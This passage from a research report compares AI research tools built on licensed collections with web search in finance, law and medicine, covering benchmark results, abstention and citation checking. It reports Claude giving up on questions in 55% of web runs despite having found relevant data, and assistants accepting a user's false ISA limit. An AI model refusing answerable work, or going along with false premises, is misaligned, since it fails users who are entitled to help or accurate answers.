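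Kim and Huang attribute Claude's large gap to two causes, each responsible for about half. Claude's search tool returned only short extracts from web pages, so it could not open a filing and read the tables. Claude also gave up in 55% of its web-only runs, either declining to answer or searching until time ran out, even though it had found relevant information. GPT-5.2 gave up in 8% and Gemini in under 1%. In one example, an extract gave a company's quarterly revenue as $45.2 billion, but Claude replied that it could not verify the figure from primary sources and suggested the company's investor relations page.

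The paper's main text says that OpenAI's and Google's search tools could open full pages and read tables in PDFs, but an appendix says that all of the tools returned only extracts. The even split between the two causes is therefore rough.

The scoring also counts a refusal and a wrong number as equal failures, although a wrong number is much more dangerous to an analyst. If the published give-up rates apply to the runs with reasoning, then on the web Claude gave a wrong figure on roughly 25% of the questions, GPT-5.2 on 21% and Gemini on 30%. Claude was far less useful than Gemini on the web, but it probably misled the user no more often. With the database, failures of both kinds totaled 9% to 11%, so the database cut wrong figures by about half or more for every model.

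### A test by the database's owner

Kim and Huang work for Daloopa. They picked values from its database and had GPT-5.1 write a question about each one, using a screenshot of the source document. They excluded values that software had tagged without human checks and values that someone had calculated, which together make up about 9% of the database. The 90.8% accuracy was therefore measured on questions with answers in the better-checked part of the database, and an analyst's own questions may not have answers there.

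The comparison is still useful because the questions and the model stayed the same, and Kim and Huang published every question, answer and search log. The advantage may be larger or smaller with other databases. Errors in Daloopa's own data, such as mislabelled figures and mistranslated names, caused 22 of the 524 failures in the database runs.

Mansouri, Pilla and colleagues (2026), academics in the Netherlands and Germany, tested licensed data on questions that the data provider did not write. In *Bypassing Document Ingestion*, they connected GPT-4o mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, to licensed data from the London Stock Exchange Group and asked it 5,703 questions from FinDER, a public set based on company filings.

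The system correctly answered 69.7% of the 990 questions on financial statements and 50% of the other questions. It found highly relevant data for two thirds of the financial statement questions but only 13% of the others, which more often asked for explanations or other text that a table of figures does not contain. The standard licence does not include the text of the filings. A stronger model would probably score higher on both groups, but it could not retrieve text outside the licence.

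### One question by two routes

One of Kim and Huang's questions shows how a model can get a wrong answer from correct data. It asks for the gun maker Smith & Wesson's loss from discontinued operations, related to its security solutions division, in the fourth quarter of fiscal 2015. The answer should be given in thousands of dollars, so the correct answer is a loss of 53 ($53,000).

To use the database, the model first looks up the company's identifier. It then lists the figures on discontinued operations and must choose the one for the security solutions division, not a company-wide total. Finally, it requests a period, often the wrong one. Smith & Wesson's fiscal year ends in April, so the fourth quarter of fiscal 2015 fell in early 2015, and the correct request is for the first calendar quarter. A model that requests the fourth calendar quarter gets data for October to December, months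 after the fiscal year ended. The analyst then sees a real figure from a trusted source, for the right company and accounting line but the wrong three months.

On the web, the model would look for the results announcement or the annual report, because US companies do not file a separate quarterly report for their fourth quarter. The calendar mistake is less likely here, because the column heading normally gives the date the quarter ended. But the model can take its figure from the wrong column, since the columns beside it usually show the full year and the same quarter a year earlier. It can also get the unit wrong, because the note that amounts are in thousands often appears only once, at the top of the table, and a search extract may leave it out. The model would then have to infer that "(53)" means a loss of $53,000, not $53 million.

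An AI tool can quote a filing and still report a figure incorrectly. *Show Your Work* (2026) tested small open models on filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and found that they could often back their figures with verifiable quotes. But mistakes in the unit or the column could still pass the automatic checks.

Mistakes about the fiscal period are the main reason the database runs reached only around 90% accuracy. In its best configuration, Claude Opus 4.5 got 46 questions wrong, 29 of them because of these mistakes. Daloopa names a fiscal year after the calendar year in which it starts, so the twelve months to March 2023 appear as 2022, but the models tended to name it after the year in which it ends. Accuracy was about 96% for companies with a December year-end, both in the US and abroad, and 64.7% for companies with a March year-end, which is common in Japan, though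 that figure comes from only 17 questions.

Forecasts caused similar errors because the database files each one under the period in which the company made it. In March 2021, the software company Domo forecast revenue of at least $56.5 million for the first quarter of fiscal 2022, but models that searched under that quarter found $60 million, from a later announcement. In another nine of the 46 errors, the model picked a similar but wrong line, such as gross production when the question asked for net.

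Kim and Huang argue that better documentation of the database's conventions could prevent most of these errors. This seems right, and it means a licensed source may be only as reliable as the instructions that come with its connector.

### Newer models on the open web

*FinFIRST* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, September 2026) is a benchmark that tests 15 newer models without licensed data. More than 50 finance experts helped to write its 123 tasks. The models had a web search tool, a tool that opens and reads web pages and PDFs, and Python for calculations.

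One task is to calculate Meta's 2025 advertising revenue in the US and Canada as a percentage of all US social media advertising revenue. The model has to find Meta's four quarterly figures, which total $85.278 billion, and an industry report that puts the US market at $117.70 billion. The answer is 72.45%, which is not quite Meta's market share because Meta's figure includes Canada and the industry's doesn't. Both definitions are in the question, but an analyst who repeated the percentage without them would overstate Meta's share of the US market.

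The experts split each task into criteria, 701 in all, covering the data, the sources and the calculation. To earn a strict pass, an answer must meet every criterion for its task. The source-verification score covers only the criteria that check whether the answer cites an authoritative and current source, preferably the original.

| Model | Strict pass | Source verification | Correct answers without full evidence |
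| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.54% | 88.68% | 8.70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.11% | 89.59% | 9.89% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 61.79% | 83.36% | 13.10% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.35% | 70.70% | 21.35% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 44.72% | 66.62% | 34.62% |
| MiniMax M3 | 37.40% | 62.97% | 21.05% |

The best two models did well on sources, but about one in ten of their correct answers lacked part of the evidence. Across all 15 models, the share was 17.48%. Professionals can't confirm the number in such an answer without redoing some of the research. Every model scored lower on calculating and writing the answer than on finding the data. An AI model, GLM-5.1, graded the answers, and its grades closely matched those of finance experts on a sample of 50. It graded only the final answers, so a model lost points if it checked a good source but didn't mention it.

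GPT-5.6 Sol's 71.54% on FinFIRST is close to GPT-5.2's 70.8% on the web in FinRetrieval, but the scores measure different things. Each FinRetrieval question has a single value as its answer, and a correct number counts even without a source. In FinFIRST, an answer fails if it leaves out a required source, and 61.8% of the tasks need a calculation. The models tested on FinFIRST are also newer, and all of them could certainly open full pages.

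The choice of questions also favours licensed data in FinRetrieval and the open web in FinFIRST. Every FinRetrieval answer is in Daloopa's database, while FinFIRST's experts revised or dropped questions that were hard mainly because the evidence was inaccessible. As in the medical comparisons, each test drew its questions from the kind of source its agents would search. FinFIRST's published ranking leaves out runs with professional data tools, so it can't show what a database would add.

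*LiveSearch* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to comparing licensed data with the open web. It took its questions and answers from a professional data service but gave the agents only web search and a page reader. The questions, all in Chinese, cover shares, funds, indices and interest rates in mainland China, Hong Kong and the US. Six current models scored between 70.9% and 76.7%, including Claude Opus 5 at 76.2% and GPT-6 Astra at 74.5%. The researchers had dropped the types of question that every model answered correctly in a trial run, so the models would probably do better on a more ordinary mix. They left testing the same agents with the professional data to future work.

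The agents usually searched enough and compared two or three pages before answering. They failed mostly because the pages used a different definition from the question. Some estimated the value of a day's trading in a US share by multiplying the number of shares traded by the closing price, although the price moves during the day and an exact figure exists. For a rarely traded Hong Kong share, some reported a day with no trades as the latest session. Others had not checked the issuing source for the yield on two-year Chinese government bonds. They gave 1.247%, from a data aggregator, when the official figure was 1.2439%, a small difference that could matter to a bond trader.

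### Better tools for free data

Licensed data usually comes in a structured form that software can query, so a test of a licensed database partly measures the benefit of structure. Some structured data is free. For example, the SEC requires companies to tag their financial statements in a machine-readable format called XBRL and publishes the tagged data through a public interface.

*FrontierFinance* (Zhang, Koyluoglu et al., 2026) compared each model's built-in web search with a set of six tools, including a search of SEC filings, market prices, a page reader and a calculator. Both used only public data. The 220 tasks resembled investment research, such as comparing what four power companies had said about growth in demand. Experts wrote 11,543 criteria for grading the answers. Claude Opus 4.8 met 33.0% of the criteria with web search and 45.0% with the six tools. GPT-5.5 rose from 20.7%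 to 43.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at about 31%.

This suggests that better tools can recover part of the advantage of paid data without a licence, but the test can't show which of the six tools caused the improvement. Zhang and colleagues work for Samaya AI, whose system came first with 56.0%, so that result deserves some caution. Samaya had less reason to favour one set of tools over the other when testing its competitors' models.

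Adding web search alone helps much less. In *FinNextAssist* (2026), a study of AI systems for financial research, web search raised GPT-5's score by 13.4 points but lowered DeepSeek-v3.2's by 3.2, and four of the eight models gained less than one point.

Free structured data has its own errors. *FinVerBench* (2026), a benchmark on checking financial statements, discarded companies whose SEC data was inconsistent because of restated accounts or differences in tagging. Companies can also add their own tags, and *Improving the Completeness and Comparability of Segment Disclosures* (2026) notes that this can make the tagged value differ from the one in the filing. Customers of data companies pay partly to have tagged data checked against the original documents.

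### Failures in ordinary use

Fewer failures are documented in finance than in law, probably because a wrong figure in an analyst's note rarely ends up in a published court opinion. One of the best-known cases involves a closed source. Bloomberg began adding AI summaries to its news articles in January 2025 and had corrected at least three dozen of them by late March, according to a *New York Times* report quoted by Roush (2025), in *Bloomberg has a rocky start with AI summaries*. When Bloomberg broke the news of President Trump's car tariffs, the article had the timing right, but the summary gave the wrong date for a broader set of tariffs. Another summary, on the sale of some steel mills, wrongly said that the United Steelworkers union opposed the mill owner's plans (The Washington Times, 2025).

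Each of Bloomberg's AI summaries was based on a single article by its own journalists, so vetting sources more carefully would not have prevented the errors. A reader who trades on an incorrect summary before opening the article could lose money even if the article is correct. Bloomberg said that 99% of the summaries met its standards and that its journalists had full control over them, but staff told Darcy (2025, *Bloomberg and the Bots*) that they could not stop the tool from publishing errors.

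The evidence on web-based assistants comes mostly from tests of consumer tools. In September 2026 the UK fintech firm Saturn reported results for 18 models on 121 financial questions. The models failed 57% of the time overall (Randall, 2026, *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*) and 88% of the time on complex questions (Chen, 2026, *Your AI Advisor Is Wrong 57% of the Time*). These failures include incomplete answers as well as wrong ones, so the figures do not show how often the models misled anyone.

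In a November 2025 test, the UK consumer group Which? asked several AI assistants how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for ISAs, which are tax-free savings accounts. The limit is £20,000, but neither ChatGPT nor Microsoft's Copilot corrected the figure. The limit is easy to find on the web, so better access to sources would not have helped. Both assistants accepted the user's false premise, as Lexis+ AI did when researchers asked it about a judge who did not exist.

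## What happens when the closed collection does not hold the answer?

Some tools usually decline to answer, and the user has to look elsewhere. Others answer from what the model learned in training, and the user may not notice the difference. The best measurement of how much abstaining reduces the number of questions answered comes from Iceland, where a tool limited to a vetted archive answered about half as many questions as the same tool with web search. The two versions were about equally accurate when they answered, so the choice between them depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

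### One service, two sets of sources

Einarsson and colleagues tested the University of Iceland's EU information service before its relaunch, as the country prepared for an August 2026 referendum on resuming talks to join the EU. A Google model wrote 287 questions based on the public debate, including comparisons with Norway and common misconceptions. The service, which runs on Google's Gemini models, answered each question twice, once using only about 670 articles from its old archive and once searching the web.

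Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed the answers. They scored each one on seven criteria, such as accuracy and readable Icelandic, and flagged any cited source they considered unfit. They produced 551 evaluations of 449 answers.

| | Archive | Web search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answered the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Factually accurate, when it answered | 89% | 85% |
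| Publishable with minor edits, when it answered | 87% | 72% |
| Cited at least one source that a reviewer flagged | 6% | 35% |

In 87% of the cases where the archive version did not answer the question, its text included a notice that the archive lacked enough information, as the researchers had instructed. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

The two figures for flagged sources aren't comparable, because reviewers could flag an archive article only for being out of date. The 35% for web search is still high, especially as the model's instructions listed trusted sites to prefer. Of the 110 flags on web pages, 87 were for untrustworthiness and the rest for irrelevance. Reviewers complained most often about partisan outlets, opinion pieces and second-hand reports cited in place of the original. The web version also never cited Iceland's public broadcaster, the country's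 most widely used news source.

Writing quality did not clearly distinguish web answers with a flagged source from the others. Reviewers thought that 73% of the flagged answers read well, against 83% of the rest, and the two groups answered the question about equally often. Neither difference was significant, but the sample may have been too small to detect a modest one. Reviewers considered far fewer of the flagged answers publishable (47% against 81%), but they had just looked at the sources, which someone reading only the answer would not have done.

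### What a wrong answer has to cost

These results suggest that, out of 100 questions, the archive version would answer about 48.5, 89% of them accurately, and the web version would answer about 91.5, 85% of them accurately.

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Archive | 43 | 5 | 52 |
| Web search | 78 | 14 | 9 |

(The second row adds up to 101 because of rounding.) Web search gives about 35 more right answers than the archive and about 8 more wrong ones. If an unanswered question counts as zero, the archive scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about four times the credit for a right one.

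The same logic applies to a single answer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) scores a right answer as +1, a wrong one as −*k* and an abstention as 0. A tool with a probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) if it answers, so it should answer only if *p* is at least *k*/(*k* + 1). If a wrong answer loses 4 points, the tool needs to be at least 80% sure. In Iceland, the web version's extra answers were right about 80% of the time, which is why the break-even penalty is close to 4 points.

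An analyst who wants background on an industry would probably lose little from a wrong answer, so the web is the better choice. For a lawyer checking a filing deadline, one wrong answer could easily do more harm than four right ones do good, in which case the archive is better. But if a wrong answer does more harm than about eight right ones do good, the archive's 5 wrong answers outweigh its 43 right ones, and someone who acts on the answers without checking them would do better using neither version.

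The break-even figure of four is quite uncertain. The two versions answered different sets of questions, so their accuracy rates are not directly comparable. Of the 179 questions on which reviewers judged both versions, web search answered 82 that the archive version did not, while the archive version answered only 8 that web search did not. The questions that only web search answered may have been harder, for example because they concerned recent events. If both versions were really 87% accurate, the break-even point would be nearly seven.

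Counting an unanswered question as zero is also debatable, because the user has to spend time looking elsewhere. If the burden of that search equals a quarter of the value of a right answer, the break-even point rises from about four to over five. The break-even point falls if the notice sends the user to a better source. The calculation also treats all errors alike, although the reviewers judged accuracy only as yes or no, without separating a slip over a date from a serious mistake.

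### What professional collections lack

The Icelandic percentages should not be applied directly to law, medicine or finance. A few hundred articles from before 2014 were bound to miss much of a 2026 debate, and a legal database with millions of documents would leave far fewer questions unanswered. The web version also had unusually little good material to search, because the topic was a political dispute and the language was Icelandic. An American doctor asking about a common drug would probably get better pages. The questions did not come from real users, and the reviewers knew which version had written each answer.

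The direction of the result probably carries over, because the narrowest professional tools, UpToDate and Ask Practical Law AI, also left more questions without a full answer than their broader competitors. The calculation carries over too, but each profession needs its own numbers.

In law, many American opinions are available only on Westlaw or Lexis, "or sometimes not even there", according to Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* Tools built on free public data are more likely than those owned by large publishers to miss unpublished opinions. Courts leave these opinions out of the official printed reports and usually don't treat them as binding, but lawyers can still cite them. The large publishers' collections also have gaps in foreign law, some of which CoCounsel covers through approved websites.

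In medicine, a tool may have only the abstract of an article if the journal is neither free nor licensed. The abstract usually reports a trial's main result but may leave out how to adjust the dose for a patient with kidney disease. In finance, small and private companies are the most likely to be missing. Daloopa covers about 4,000 companies, a fraction of the tens of thousands listed on stock exchanges worldwide. A licence can also leave out a type of information. The one that Mansouri and colleagues tested did not include the text of company filings.

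When a closed collection lacks the full answer, it usually still holds part of it. For example, the tool finds a paper's abstract but not the dose, or a company's revenue but not the reason it fell. This makes it harder for the model to abstain, because the documents it receives are clearly about the right subject.

### Filling the gap from memory

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a test for whether the documents hold an answer. The context (the text that the model receives) is sufficient if someone could construct a plausible, definite answer from it. If the question is where Bob was born, a page that gives only his mother's birthplace is not sufficient, but one that gives the wrong birthplace for Bob is, because the test does not check whether the answer is true.

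The 2024 models often gave wrong answers when the context was insufficient. Providing documents also seemed to make them more likely to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions without documents and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 19%. Part of this drop was appropriate, since the documents answered some of the questions.

Blocking every answer that lacks sufficient context would block many correct ones, because the models were right 35% to 62% of the time without it. Sometimes they had learned the answer in training, and sometimes the documents supplied one missing piece. Joren and colleagues got better results by combining a check on the documents with the model's confidence. Among the questions the models answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2 to 10 percentage points.

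#### Documents that nearly answer the question

In the *DeclineCraft* benchmark, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested whether 27 models would admit that they did not know, using only questions that the documents could not answer. The documents were a March 2025 version of a fan-written encyclopedia of the video game Minecraft, and the 300 questions were about things added to the game later. On average, the models admitted that they did not know in 17% of cases without documents and 56% with one search, so even with documents they failed to do so on nearly half of the questions.

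When models could search up to two more times, the average fell to 46%, while accuracy on answerable questions barely changed. In one example, a model correctly abstained after one search, then searched again, found a passage about a similar creature and based its answer on that. Research tools that search repeatedly could have the same weakness, although stronger models with better instructions may well avoid it. Neither larger nor newer models were significantly better at abstaining.

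Some models answered that the thing in the question did not exist. Asked how much protection copper horse armour gives, one replied that it was not a recognised item and would therefore give none. The armour exists, but the documents predate it. Similarly, a legal tool whose collection ends in 2025 could tell a lawyer that *Trump v. Slaughter* does not exist. This is worse than abstaining, because the tool presents a gap in its collection as a fact about the law.

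Models are less likely to abstain when a document contains part of the answer. In *CLADE* (2026), one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, abstained on 84% of questions when the pages did not mention the answer, but on 55% when they gave only its general category. In one example, all five models tested picked a type of bacterial pneumonia instead of abstaining.

#### Telling the tool to abstain

Instructions can greatly reduce unsupported claims. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, gave two models reference material that covered only some parts of a three-part question. For example, a student asks whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English score the course requires and whether an average of 70% is enough, but the material covers only the first two. Without instructions on how to use the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the missing parts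 and Llama 3.1 8B on 90%. Adding one sentence that told them to answer only from the material and point out what it did not cover cut these rates to 0% and 6%.

The models still tended to overstate their sources. They turned "most programmes require 6.5" into a statement that the required score is 6.5. When a stricter AI judge graded the answers, it found an added or exaggerated claim in 17% to 19% of the parts that the material did cover. This was a small pilot with 30 cases, all written by one person, but the same error would be a risk in legal work, where "most courts" could become "courts".

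Do Rosario and colleagues found that commercial products vary much more. They loaded the same 1,000 documents into document-search products from OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai and asked 1,000 factual questions. The documents turned out not to contain the answers to 18 of the questions. The researchers asked each product these 18 questions three times and counted any answer as a failure.

| Product | Answered although the documents lacked the answer | Accuracy when it answered, all questions |
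| --- | --- | --- |
| CustomGPT.ai | 17% | 97.5% |
| OpenAI | 22% | 98.0% |
| Google | 98% | 97.0% |

A buyer who looked only at accuracy would see almost no difference between these products. When the documents lacked an answer, Google's product nearly always gave one anyway, although the researchers had told it to rely on the documents and explained how to decline. The Icelandic service, which also ran on Gemini models, usually abstained. The difference could come from model size, the wording of the instructions or the type of question, so a buyer can't assume that an instruction will work. It is safer to test the product with questions that its documents cannot answer.

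Do Rosario and colleagues work for CustomGPT.ai. The 18 questions are too few to distinguish its product from OpenAI's, which had the best overall score, but the difference from Google's product is too large to be chance.

When the three products filled a gap, they were right in 45 of 74 cases, or 61%. If the Icelandic archive version had filled its gaps from memory with the same success, it would have given about 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones per 100 questions. That is worse than web search on both counts, so the archive's advantage depended on abstaining. The 61% comes from general knowledge questions, and a model's memory may be less reliable on an obscure statute or a small company's accounts.

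Training a model to abstain more can also make it decline questions it could have answered. Thakur and colleagues tested a small model trained for this purpose. It correctly abstained on 89% of unanswerable questions, up from 36% before the training, but attempted only 44% of the questions it could have answered.

Instructions to abstain are also less useful when the documents contain a wrong answer instead of none. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models and found that such an instruction worked when the evidence was missing but not when a passage gave a plausible wrong answer.

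### When real cases look invented

Incomplete collections also make citations harder to check, because a lookup that finds nothing may mean either that the case was invented or that the database does not have it.

LawDroid, a legal technology company, sells a checker that looks up citations in CourtListener. For LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI, a Fail-Safe Against AI Citation Hallucinations* (2025), a reviewer added a couple of invented citations to a real appeal brief and uploaded it. The checker caught the invented citations but also marked as invalid a number of citations the reviewer knew were valid.

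The result of a lookup also depends on when it is run. CourtListener's lookup tool held nearly ten million citations when Free Law Project launched it in April 2024, according to *Citation Lookup API* (2024). The current documentation, *Citation Lookup and Verification API*, lists 18,119,492, so the tool can now find some real cases that it could not find in 2024.

Unpublished opinions are the hardest to check, because lawyers often cite them by a Westlaw number that is of little use without a subscription. Practice Source's *Two Solutions for Hallucinated Citations to Unpublished Cases* reviewed recent filings with invented citations and found that most included at least one false Westlaw number. Free databases are therefore weakest on a type of citation that AI tools often invent.

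Courts can search more than one source. In a case from Charlotin's public database of court decisions about AI-generated errors, a judge looked for a decision called *Hogan v. Allstate Insurance Co.* by its Westlaw number, then searched the federal courts' filing system for a case between those parties. The judge could not find the decision, but wrote only that the case did not exist "as far as the Court can tell".

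#### How large the error can be

Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, measured the effect by checking the same answers against two versions of one database. Four AI models answered 100 questions about Ukrainian law, and software checked whether each article of law they cited appeared in the database, which records citations from court decisions. With an early version, which held about 467,000 citation records, 15% to 21% of the models' citations seemed to be invented. With a later version, which held 331 million, the figure was 0.1% to 1.1%.

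The early database lacked whole sections of the law, including six consecutive articles on customs penalties and the articles on war crimes. Ovcharov checked 54 citations that this database had flagged in a fifth tool's answers against a separate register of legislation, and all 54 were real. The larger database flagged only four citations in the models' answers. Two had article numbers beyond the end of the code, so they were certainly invented. One was a real article that no court decision in the database had cited. The fourth may have been a repealed article, but Ovcharov could not tell.

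The ranking of the four models also changed with the database, and none of the differences between them was statistically reliable. A company could therefore change how its product compares with a rival's by choosing which database to check against. Ovcharov, who works for a Ukrainian legal AI company, had published the higher figures as real error rates in an earlier version of the paper. He now recommends that anyone who reports such a rate also give the size and date of the database. He expects the problem to be worse where lawyers mainly cite cases, as in the United States, because case databases are less complete than statute databases.

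The same issue arises when checking references in research papers. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17% of the references in 50 survey papers about AI could not be traced. In a corrected version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), he found 13 invented references among 9,012, or 0.14%. Most of the original error came from software that misread the PDF files, and a smaller part came from 19 real works missing from the indexes he searched.

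Finding a record does not prove that a reference is sound either. Nine of İlter's 13 invented references mixed details of a real work with false authors and an altered title or venue. Two of those nine carried the real work's identification number, so a lookup by number would have confirmed them. The indexes contain errors too. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), a study of invented references in papers on language technology, describes a nonexistent paper that Google Scholar listed.

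## How do closed and open sources go out of date?

A closed collection may lack a new ruling, guideline or set of accounts until its owner adds it. The web usually has the new document quickly but also keeps the old one, often without a warning that it is out of date. A vetted collection is safer against outdated material only if someone marks that material and the model receives the mark. Legal databases come closest to doing this, while AI tools that search scientific papers often fail to warn about retracted ones.

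Closed and open sources go out of date through three separate delays. The publication delay runs from an event, such as a ruling or a trial result, to the first document that reports it. The entry delay runs from publication until the document enters the corpus. The marking delay runs from a change until someone removes the old version from the corpus or labels it as superseded.

The Supreme Court releases its opinions when it announces them, so the opinion in *Trump v. Slaughter* was available almost immediately. The Congressional Research Service published a briefing on it three days later. Medical guidelines take longer to catch up. *Closing the Guideline Gap* (Reddy, Danford and colleagues, 2026) reports a median lag of two years between pivotal trials in one area of heart medicine and the guidelines. During those two years, a web search or a closed collection of journals can find the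 trial, but a collection limited to guidelines cannot.

New information also reaches the web quickly, since search engines can pick up a prominent new page within hours. But outdated pages can stay unmarked for a long time because nobody is responsible for marking them. A law firm that explained in 2024 why *Humphrey's Executor* was still binding has little reason to correct the article later. The old article also reads as if it were current, because its writer believed it at the time. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding*, a 2026 paper on conflicting documents, reproduces this problem in its test material, where the date is the only sign that a document is outdated.

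### What a refresh schedule leaves stale

Clinical references describe their updates differently. Medscape says its AI is "updated continuously" as new studies, guidelines and articles appear. Evidence-Based Medicine Guidelines' *Update Information* (2026) gives one date for the whole resource, which was 6 July 2026 in the version available in mid-August. BMJ Best Practice says it constantly monitors for new guidelines and drug alerts, which can trigger an update to a topic at any time. A promise to add new material quickly covers only the entry delay, not how soon someone revises the older articles that the new material contradicts.

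Suppose a reference has 10,000 entries, 4% of them change each year at evenly spread times, and the publisher refreshes everything every 90 days. A change then takes 45 days on average to appear in the reference, so about 0.5% of entries (0.04 × 45/365), or roughly 49, are out of date at a typical moment. That number rises to about 99 just before a refresh.

When half a percent of entries are stale, more than half a percent of questions will be about them, because doctors look up a drug when they hear that the advice on it has changed. If a recently changed entry attracts ten times as many questions as an ordinary one, nearly 5% of all questions will be about a stale entry.

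The same formula, the yearly rate of change multiplied by the average delay, applies to the other delays. If guidelines take two years to catch up with the evidence, about 8% of entries will be behind the evidence at any time, sixteen times the share due to the refresh schedule. If nobody marks old versions, after ten years about a third of topics would have at least one superseded version in the corpus beside the current one. (This assumes that changes fall on topics at random, but they probably cluster in fast-moving fields.) An archive that nobody refreshes, like the Icelandic one frozen in 2013, falls further behind each year.

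### Overruled decisions

Legal publishers have the most developed system for marking outdated documents. Their citators, KeyCite on Westlaw and Shepard's on Lexis, use both software and human editors, but they are less consistent than their reputation suggests.

Legal Tech Monitor's *Filevine takes on Shepard's and KeyCite* (2026) describes a 2018 study by Paul Hellyer, a law librarian. Hellyer reviewed 357 pairs of cases in which at least one of three citators had recorded that the later case treated the earlier one negatively. All three citators agreed on 53 pairs. Of the 357 pairs, Shepard's missed or mislabelled the treatment in 33%, KeyCite in 38% and Bloomberg's BCite in 72%.

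Most of these errors probably concerned treatment milder than overruling. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) reused 239 of Hellyer's pairs, and the earlier decision had lost its force in only 30 of them. The citators also differ in how often they mark a case. LexisNexis' *Shepard's Signal vs. Westlaw KeyCite* (2026) compared the two on 1,000 cases and found that KeyCite left more than three quarters without a flag, while Shepard's had an indicator on nearly every case. LexisNexis has a commercial interest in that comparison, and a missing flag may just mean that no court has criticised the case. But an AI tool that treats a missing flag as approval could be wrong.

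Both publishers have connected their citators to their AI products. Thomson Reuters says that Deep Research takes KeyCite's red and yellow flags into account, and that a case's direct history appears within 24 hours of a reported opinion loading to Westlaw. Direct history normally means what happened to the same case on appeal. *Humphrey's Executor* lost its authority in a different case 91 years later. Editors add that kind of history, and Thomson Reuters gives no time limit for it. The editors surely acted quickly on a Supreme Court ruling that made headlines, but they may take longer when a state appeals court abandons one of its own older decisions with little publicity.

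Lexis+ AI puts an orange "At Risk" sign, with a short explanation, on a case that relied on a point of law from another case that a court later overruled, according to LexisNexis (2025). The sign warns the reader, but LexisNexis does not say whether the model takes it into account when it writes the answer. A newer feature, Shepard's Verify, confirms that a cited authority "exists and is retrievable", according to LawNext's *LexisNexis expands Lexis with Protégé* (2026), so *Humphrey's Executor* would pass that check.

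Flags apply to whole decisions, so they could not have prevented the *Arturo D.* error, in which the abandoned rule came from a case that was still good law. Filevine, a legal software company, has built a citator that works on passages instead. The lawyer highlights the sentences they want to rely on, and the software looks for later opinions that undercut them. It follows citations and also searches for similar reasoning, so it can find contradictory decisions even when neither cites the other. Language models then summarise the conflicts. However, a lawyer who checks one passage may not learn that a court reversed the decision on another issue, as the product manager confirmed to Legal Tech Monitor. Filevine's collection also had no statutes or regulations at the time.

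#### Can a model do without the flags?

Models do not reliably spot an overruling in the text of an opinion, so they may still need a citator. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, gave five models the full text of Supreme Court opinions that explicitly overruled earlier cases, and asked which cases the Court had overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly named every overruled case in 73% of the 236 examples, and GPT-5 did so in 71%. GPT-5's score was 82% on opinions since 1954 and 35% on those before 1882. When asked whether the Court had overruled a specific earlier case, GPT-5 wrongly answered no in 55 of the 236 examples.

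Demir and Canbaz gave their models an easier task, supplying only the paragraphs of the later case that discussed the earlier one. The best model put 79.1% of the pairs in the correct one of five categories but recognised only 21 of the 30 invalidated decisions. Both studies used models from 2025, and current ones would probably do better. But even a model that made no mistakes would need access to the later opinion.

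### Changed guidelines and drug labels

Medical literature can take time to reflect a change to a drug's label. After the drug sacituzumab govitecan lost its US approval for urothelial cancer, which mostly affects the bladder, the European Association of Urology removed its recommendations for the drug from its 2025 guideline. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper on outdated cancer advice, uses this case to show how a model with older knowledge could recommend the drug and delay a better option or a clinical trial. The drug is still used for breast cancer, so a tool that checks only whether regulators have approved it would miss the problem.

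Giving a model the new guideline helps a great deal when it is the only version supplied. *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* tested GPT-4 a few days after the World Health Organization released its 2024 hepatitis B guideline. The test used five cases, written for the study, in which the 2015 and 2024 guidelines called for different treatment. GPT-4's recommendations matched the 2024 guideline 51% of the time without access to it and 91% with it.

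The results are less clear when models receive old and new advice together. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,709 changes to recommendations from successive versions of guidelines. They gave 14 models the old recommendation along with evidence from the new guideline, and asked for up-to-date advice.

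| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Included the whole change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |

An answer could leave out a minor detail of the change and still be correct. Two clinicians reviewed 300 of the answers from Qwen3-4B, a small model, and judged 144 of them incomplete, including 61 that were also clinically wrong. The model used the old advice outright in 5.9% of its answers. More often, it followed the new guideline but left out part of it, such as a condition on which patients should get the treatment.

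Web search can lead a model to the wrong answer even after it has found the right guideline. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, wrote 721 multiple-choice questions in which one option matched the current guideline and another matched an older version. GPT-5 chose the current advice 79.7% of the time without tools, and 85.3% and 76.6% of the time with two different sets of research tools. In one failure, the software had found the right guideline in a medical archive, but a web search then brought in other documents and the model chose the wrong answer. Guan and colleagues attribute the error to the conflict between the sources. This single example shows that old or inconsistent pages can do harm, but not how often they do.

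### Retracted papers

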